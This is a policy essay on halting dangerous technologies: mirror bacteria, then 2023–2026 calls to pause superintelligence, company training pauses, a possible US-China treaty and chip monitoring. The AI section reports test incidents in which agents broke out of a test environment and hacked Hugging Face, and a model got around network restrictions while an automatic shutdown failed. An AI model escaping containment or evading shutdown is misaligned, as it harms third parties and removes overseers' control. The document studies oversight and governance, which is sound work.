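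Very little of this is binding. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026. The American policy comes closest, but a private company or a foundation could still pay for the work. The scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But some laboratories have declared a viable mirror cell to be their goal, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a study by the research organisation RAND.

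Most experts think the ability to make mirror bacteria is ten to thirty years away, the range RAND gives in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). Chemists can make mirror versions of some proteins and of short stretches of DNA, but nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. But Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. His remark is compatible with the longer estimates, since starting the work is far from finishing it, but it is a reason not to rely on them.

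Some biologists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that the alarm is premature. Mirror bacteria would be unable to digest much of the world's food, though some bacteria live on simple nutrients that have no mirror form. The biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Perrin may be right about patients in a good hospital, but nobody could treat wild animals, forests and crops this way, and the WHO thinks protecting all the affected species would probably be impossible.

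These objections lower the probability of a catastrophe without making it negligible, and a halt would sacrifice very little, because chemists can make the useful products, mirror molecules for medicines, without any living mirror cell. Researchers can also test Perrin's claims safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, already offers grants for such work.

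It is harder to decide how far ahead of the finished organism to stop. Much of the argument concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. It would make some mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also supply one of the most difficult parts of a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, a biochemist who runs a company working on mirror proteins, warns against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome", because one small violation would then be enough to cause it. Gérard Escher, a science-policy adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few narrow red lines to a framework that tries to anticipate every danger. A ban on making mirror ribosomes that work well enough to run a cell would fit both positions, because it would be narrow and would still leave several difficult steps between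 a violation and a living organism.

### Timing and scope

The five dates show how much earlier the halt came in some of these cases than in others:

| Technology | First credible warning | First working demonstration | Entrenchment | Decision to halt | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | 1971 | 1996 in sheep, never in people | Never | March 1997 (US funding) | March 2001 (European protocol) |
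| Gene-edited embryos | 2015 for CRISPR | 2018 | Beginning in 2025 | December 2015 (voluntary) | December 2015 (US), March 2021 (Chinese criminal law) |
| More dangerous viruses | 2003 | 2011 | Partial by 2011 | January 2012 (voluntary) | October 2014 (US funding) |
| Mirror bacteria | 1992 or December 2024 | None | None | July 2026 (US funding) | July 2026 (US funding) |

Acting early helped with cloning and has helped so far with mirror bacteria, because nobody's career or company depends on either. By the time the public heard about the flu experiments, the researchers already had grants, staff and a scientific case for them, and they resisted restrictions. But an early warning without enforcement can fail within three years, as it did with gene-edited embryos, because one determined scientist can break a voluntary halt.

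A halt is also easier to apply if it covers something anyone can recognise. A cloned child, a baby from an edited embryo and a mirror cell are all fairly clear. It is harder to identify "research that could make a virus more dangerous", because even honest experts disagree about what an experiment will produce. As a result, the virus rules have sometimes had gaps and sometimes stopped harmless work.

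Recognising a violation is enough only if someone can still limit the damage. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and China could punish him and deter others, but a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain. Governments therefore also need to forbid some of the earlier steps towards mirror life, even though this will block a little useful research. They should pass these laws now, while drug companies have no mirror ribosomes to defend, and the countries with the most advanced laboratories should go first.

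## 2023 to 2026: calls to halt advanced AI and the responses to them

Like mirror bacteria, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) does not exist yet. Nobody makes money from the early steps towards a mirror bacterium, but the companies that want to build superintelligence already sell its predecessors to hundreds of millions of people. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and finally the heads of those companies have called for a halt or a slowdown. By 5 December 2026, no government had ordered either. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their training runs and releases, mostly for a few weeks.

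### Open letters and a summit

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It called for all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

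No laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Italy's privacy regulator did block ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for about four weeks in April, but over its handling of personal data.

At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy for them to sign because it included no call to stop anything. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. Their agreement did not halt any work either, but Britain set up an institute to test new models. The institute still exists, as Downs's theory of public attention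 would predict.

Companies also promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not releasing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and other developers followed. Anthropic also committed to defining each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version did set thresholds for the next level. Both accounts can be true. Such a policy is weak because the company can change a commitment before having to meet it.

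An open letter of October 2025 went much further by demanding a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. According to Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the ban could be lifted once there was scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories were therefore asking for a moratorium, but they did not say who would judge whether these conditions had been met. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing had not said who would judge their conditions either, and He Jiankui took advantage of that.

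### OpenAI's two pauses

The first delays in 2026 affected individual models. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. In a later post quoted by the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. By the end of the month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed a statement on the pace of development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated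 AI development". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The biologists behind the Berg letter had avoided this criticism by stopping their own experiments first, but they could count on their main competitors to stop too, while an AI company that stops alone can't count on its rivals to do the same.

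OpenAI nevertheless acted alone in early August, pausing part of its work on a forthcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams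 the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* points out that OpenAI's rival Meta was speeding up at the time.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model got around the network restrictions in a test and reached an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the test by hand. OpenAI then suspended all training, evaluation and use of software tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the fault (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). It resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In November the company described a new central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in Chinese).

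These pauses probably made OpenAI's research safer, and the company said the September pause hurt it competitively. They did not keep powerful models from the public for long. By December, a version of Astra was among the strongest models on sale. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace.

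### Coxon, the bills and Amodei's essay

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned. According to Miotti, Coxon warned that developers of superintelligence themselves think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Within three days more than 70 British parliamentarians had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ban superintelligence. They could respond so quickly because Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, had already been promoting a bill, which the member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. The bill would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Kingdon thought a policy window required a ready proposal of this kind. But British bills from outside the government seldom become law unless ministers adopt them. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced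 legislation with a similar aim.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over much of the internet.

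Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

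Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

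Altman also promised evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which will place six people in the company for four months. They can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems if their assessment requires it. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings simply because it dislikes them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they give less access than Altman promised.

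### What governments did

World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in the week of 21 September. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei both addressed the Security Council. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls but asked countries to act on their own, starting by requiring companies to get a licence before developing or releasing a system. That would be a halt by default, as the United States has had for new medicines since 1962.

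President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His vice president, J.D. Vance, had told companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but Trump answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins". The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports that Beijing dismissed the slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, it doesn't require governments to stop anything.

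On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

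Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist. The accord does not stop or slow development. It could still be useful if Congress turned it into law, a possibility the text mentions.

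### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had fixed over 18,000 security faults in its own systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and that Amodei promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January.

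Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model they consider too dangerous. A waiting period would slow research by less than its length, because staff could keep using the previous model.

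The company delays of 2026 compare as follows:

| Company | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks (longer for the largest run) | Safeguards might not keep up |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Eleven days | A model got around network restrictions |
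| Anthropic, from November | Start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks | Stronger security and alignment |

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these limits could rise as safeguards improved. They wrote that even a system designed to follow human intentions might be uncontrollable if people could not understand it. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026), and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no numerical limit, timetable or enforcer.

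It does suggest a measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the N pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. A company can calculate perplexity with little computation, and several companies could compare scores on the same text if none of them had trained their models on it.

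But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. OpenAI recognises that other tests would be needed as well. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company decided to publish its own scores over time despite their commercial sensitivity. That is more useful than the pledge never to lose control, because outsiders can see the scores.

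### Can anyone check a company's pause?

Tech Trenches makes the best case against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In its stock market prospectus of 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and listed safety measures among the risks to its revenue. It presented the delay as responsible leadership only after its shares had begun trading. It released new products throughout the autumn, and its share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

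The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors risks legal action. But the critics are right that a pause does little to reassure a rival if only the company pausing can measure it. During the nuclear test moratorium, each government could at least detect the others' larger explosions, but OpenAI has no comparable way to detect a training run at Anthropic. OpenAI said in its November statement that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

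Evaluators inside the companies could fill part of this gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report. An evaluator who could confirm when a training run started would reveal few trade secrets and answer the critics' simplest complaint.

The charge of self-interest is partly justified. Government testing and a 90-day wait would be easier for Anthropic to pay for than for a smaller company trying to catch up. A draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, was also much weaker than Amodei's public proposal. It would have let officials ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That is a good reason to judge the company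 by the bill it eventually supports, but not to reject the restrictions. The limits on CFCs were worth having even though DuPont wanted its European competitors to face the same limits in 1986.

### Prohibition, and the fear of losing the lead

Miotti argues that slowing down "would do nothing" about the danger of extinction, because the companies would reach superintelligence anyway. He wants governments to ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes them, and that Amodei has not said whether he would want one that included everybody. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause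 if all other companies and countries joined.

Miotti is right that a slowdown without a stopping point only postpones the danger. But "nothing" is too strong, because the time could go into better safeguards, and a prohibition would need much of the same monitoring. His own proposal has a definition problem. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control, but an inspector could be sure that a system fitted this description only after somebody had built it. Officials who regulate research on dangerous viruses have the same problem.

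A law could instead restrict something visible earlier, such as the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Aguirre wants to halt recursive self-improvement and Amodei wants a speed limit on it, so the two camps are closer on this point than in their slogans. The practice is already spreading. Anthropic's index, quoted by Tech Trenches, shows its model Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated that abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. Congress should regulate this use of AI first, because in another year the laboratories may depend on it for most of their research.

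Whether a slowdown would give China the lead depends on its length, though Trump objects that any slowdown would. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down at all, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day delay between a quarter and a half. The United States can take one such delay and stay ahead, but repeated delays would add up. A halt of several years that China ignored would eliminate the lead.

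Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while the American lead grows over the next three to five years, then negotiating from strength. According to the Indian Express, his suggested starting points include tests before powerful models are released and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Baruch also asked the weaker side to accept limits while the stronger side kept its advantage, and the Soviet Union refused. The *Global Times* has already objected to Amodei's plan on the same grounds. The narrow agreements are more promising, because neither country gains much if terrorists can make a biological weapon.

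### Was 2023 too early?

AI was much less entrenched when the first letter appeared:

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | 100 million (November) | 1.2 billion (September) |
| OpenAI's revenue | $200 million (forecast for the year) | Nearly $70 billion (annual rate in the autumn) |
| Money raised by Anthropic | $450 million (May) | $81.3 billion (stock listing, November) |
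| Military use | Forbidden by OpenAI's terms | AI tools used in the American war with Iran |

OpenAI announced the user numbers, Reuters reported the revenue forecast in December 2022, and the later revenue figure comes from an NDTV Profit headline. UA.News calls Anthropic's listing the largest in history. Index funds have since had to buy the shares, so many savers now own part of Anthropic without having chosen to. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. The developers also rely on their own products. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

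A halt to superintelligence would leave ChatGPT available. It would mainly hurt investors who had paid for future growth, and it would worry armed forces that expect their enemies to carry on. As with multiple-warhead missiles, people have built plans around the technology before it works. The other dates are less clear. Specialists had warned about uncontrollable AI for decades, and the May 2023 statement put the warning before governments, but the agents' behaviour in July 2026 was the first evidence that many officials found persuasive. No one has demonstrated a working superintelligence, no government has decided to halt its development, and no binding rule prohibits it.

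Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act as agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the formula for the value of a pause, q, the chance of learning whether the technology was harmful, was close to zero. Amodei now wants to lengthen the period between the first models worth studying and the first really dangerous ones. A six-month pause in 2023 would not have done this, because it would have delayed every later model by about six months.

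The opposite view is that a pause would have cost far less in 2023. Six months of OpenAI's revenue was about $100 million under the 2023 forecast and would be about $35 billion at the 2026 rate. A company can keep selling its existing models during a training pause, so these figures don't measure the cost of one, but they show how much more the company now has to protect. By the time models are dangerous enough to study, businesses and shareholders will usually already rely on them, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

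On the narrow question of research, Amodei is right. But the 2023 letter also called for shared safety rules and independent auditors, which did not depend on more capable models. Amodei called for regulation in testimony to the Senate that July. Companies could have admitted auditors, and Congress could have let a regulator stop a training run, without a pause. Doing so would have cost very little when the largest developer expected to earn $200 million a year. The six companies that signed the White House accord now have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, 45 months after the letter called for them.

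## How long an AI agreement would take and how long the option to halt may last

A halt to advanced AI that lasted more than a few months would need at least the United States and China to take part. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed only to set up a hotline. A treaty between them would probably take years to negotiate. In the meantime chips will spread and training methods will improve, and at some point nobody may be able to enforce a halt.

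### Four years from alarm to signature

In the spring of 2023, Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated how long it would take to agree on a treaty banning training runs likely to produce powerful AI that its makers could not control. Under the treaty, countries would check on each other. He counted from a "risk awareness moment", when policy elites, and probably the public too, are worried enough to make extreme measures possible. He guessed that countries would sign an agreement about four years later, and gave a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight years.

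Guest began with the average length of past negotiations, weighting five groups of agreements by how relevant he thought they were:

| Type of agreement | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
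| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

The inspection agreements contribute two-fifths of the total, but they fit the AI case poorly. Countries without nuclear weapons had to sign them after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments with no plans for a bomb may have been in no hurry. Guest also counted the years until each inspection agreement took effect, whereas he stopped counting at signature for the other four groups. Those four groups average about 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.8).

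However, the table includes only agreements that governments concluded, so it leaves out failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan and the ban on multiple warheads. Guest accounted for failure separately. He put the chance that the alarm would lead to serious talks at about 40%, even if campaigners pushed hard. He got this by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that talks with China would then begin. He assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first. That assumption is optimistic, since the talks on a complete nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963 were serious and still failed.

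Guest expected fear to make leaders move faster than usual. But they might also stall while they learned more about the danger, and some months would pass between the alarm and the first formal meeting. His adjustments took only half a year off the average. The five months that the Chernobyl conventions took are a poor guide, because an AI treaty would require far more, including access for foreign inspectors to data centres. The test ban talks had stalled over inspectors.

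Guest's estimate counts from when leaders become alarmed, and it is doubtful that they have, since both Washington and Beijing rejected a slowdown in September 2026. If they became alarmed at the end of 2026, the estimate implies that an agreement would be signed around the end of 2030, with a range from late 2028 to late 2034. Guest thought alarm in one of the two governments might be enough, because that government could offer the other something in return. He gave a 70% chance that countries would mostly be following the agreement within six months of signing it.

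### What the treaty would control

A ready draft could save some of that time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead and any other country could join. The treaty would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

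Inspectors can check such a limit because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Governments would locate the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a leading Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would work on site, checking that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

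The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that defied the treaty would face sanctions, and as a last resort, treaty members might disrupt those countries' AI projects by other means.

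People could keep using existing AI during the halt. It might last for decades, until researchers had spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and everyone would forgo useful inventions. They also admit that the political will did not exist, and suggest starting with information-sharing and building up in stages.

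Barnett, who helped write that draft, uses much the same design in his August 2026 paper and asks what could defeat it. He explains that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no company can prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres.

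His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so officials negotiating in 2027 might have to decide whether such a model is already in use. If they decided it was, they would have to drop the most attractive part of the draft, free use of existing AI.

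### How the option could disappear

Barnett describes fifteen developments in four groups that could make a halt much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could undo each one:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Tricks that defeat monitoring | Too many untracked chips; chip production that nobody can track | |
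| Limits on training | | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research limits | Better algorithms; new methods that need less computing |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running |
| Politics | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; lack of credible punishment | Dependence on AI; war or shifting alliances | |

Most of the reversible developments are political. A president can change course on inspections, and an election can weaken a lobby, but nobody can recall a copied model or make researchers forget an algorithm. Governments that wait for the politics to improve may therefore lose the means of control while they wait. The developments also make one another worse. For example, better algorithms make every untracked chip more dangerous because people can do more with it.

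Algorithms may be the most urgent problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10,000 chips to train today. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, it will fit on the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored after t years, where

10,000 ÷ rᵗ = 16

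That takes 5.9 years with r = 3 and 1.6 years with r = 60. For a model that would need 100,000 chips today, it takes 8.0 and 2.1 years, respectively.

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that progress continues at the same rate until the treaty begins, that each training run takes as long as before, and that methods designed for huge clusters work equally well on tiny ones. The higher estimates of progress may also turn out to be wrong. But Guest's four years lie in the middle of the resulting range, so a treaty negotiated at that speed could arrive in good time or years too late. Nobody yet knows whether D is shorter than C − E, in the earlier notation.

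AI may also speed up the rest of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI systems doing research to produce a century's worth of progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions still work at roughly their present pace. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. At that rate, forty years' worth of technical change would happen during four years of treaty talks. Aligned AI advisers could help the negotiators, but legislatures' timetables and diplomats' need for sleep would still limit how fast the talks could go.

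Barnett doubts that there will be a clear warning just before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, what a model will be able to do once it is trained, or how to test whether it could start producing dangerous successors by itself. He therefore concludes that governments should act early. His argument is convincing for inexpensive precautions, but it cannot settle the case for expensive ones, because nobody can tell whether the point of no return is decades away or already past.

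### Five inexpensive steps

Barnett proposes five measures that would not stop any AI work but would make a later halt possible:

- find out where the existing AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location at all times
- keep chip manufacture in few places by controlling exports of the machines that make chips
- pay for research on ways to tell training from ordinary use that even a hostile government could not defeat
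- require AI companies to report their models' abilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers
- exchange information with China, including the locations of large data centres.

By the logic of option value, such steps are worth taking even if a halt is unlikely, because they keep that choice open with little sacrifice. But some of them work against each other. Export controls hinder China, whose cooperation the plan requires, and give it a reason to build its own supply chain. A list of data centres would reassure a rival but also give it targets, as the survey of Soviet uranium would have in 1946. Barnett would also encourage small users to rent computing from large companies instead of buying chips, which would give those companies more power. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear such concentration of power and want data centres and the key parts of the chip industry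 spread across democratic countries.

These aims are compatible if the number of countries stays small and all accept inspections. The United States should start with location and incident reporting, which it can require of its own companies without asking China. It should offer to exchange information before it tightens export controls further.

### Now, later or not at all

Scher and colleagues want the halt itself to begin as soon as governments can agree on it. Their main reasons are that there is no reliable warning and that controls would have to become much more intrusive once a dangerous model existed. They think governments probably have no large secret AI facilities yet but may build some as they recognise the military stakes. They also think a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure many experts accept, would be intolerable in any other industry.

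People who prefer to wait share Amodei's view that extra time is most valuable once researchers have models worth studying. Those models might also do much of the alignment work, so a short pause could achieve what would take people decades. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the alignment problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. Nobody has shown that waiting to pause would fail, but anyone relying on that plan needs to know when to halt development and be able to do so quickly.

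Governments could not halt AI development quickly today. If an agreement takes four years, the United States and China would have had to start negotiating in 2025 to be able to pause in 2029. People who disagree about when to pause still need the same draft treaty, chip records and trained inspectors, so their disagreement matters less than it seems. Governments should begin that work now, whatever date they favour.

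Opponents of any halt most often point to rival countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies use this argument even against rules much weaker than a halt. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, partly to keep the United States from losing to China, but the moratorium never became law. Abiri answers that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety, citing one measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

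That is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish safety rules, but it does not support one country halting alone, because a country that stops will soon fall behind if its rivals catch up that quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They therefore insist on a joint halt, which would require the four years of negotiation discussed earlier.

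Other opponents fear what the world would lose by halting AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes several of them to disagree with them. The writer Scott Alexander put the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50% if people never get advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, who did not write the August paper, thought an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

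Alexander's estimate is about never having advanced AI, so it is a weak argument against a ten-year delay. The police-state objection is more serious, but it applies most strongly to a late halt. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and a limited number of researchers. If a home computer could ever do it, they would have to search homes. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring consumers' computers would be wrong. They also argue that the present course carries more risk of tyranny, since it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

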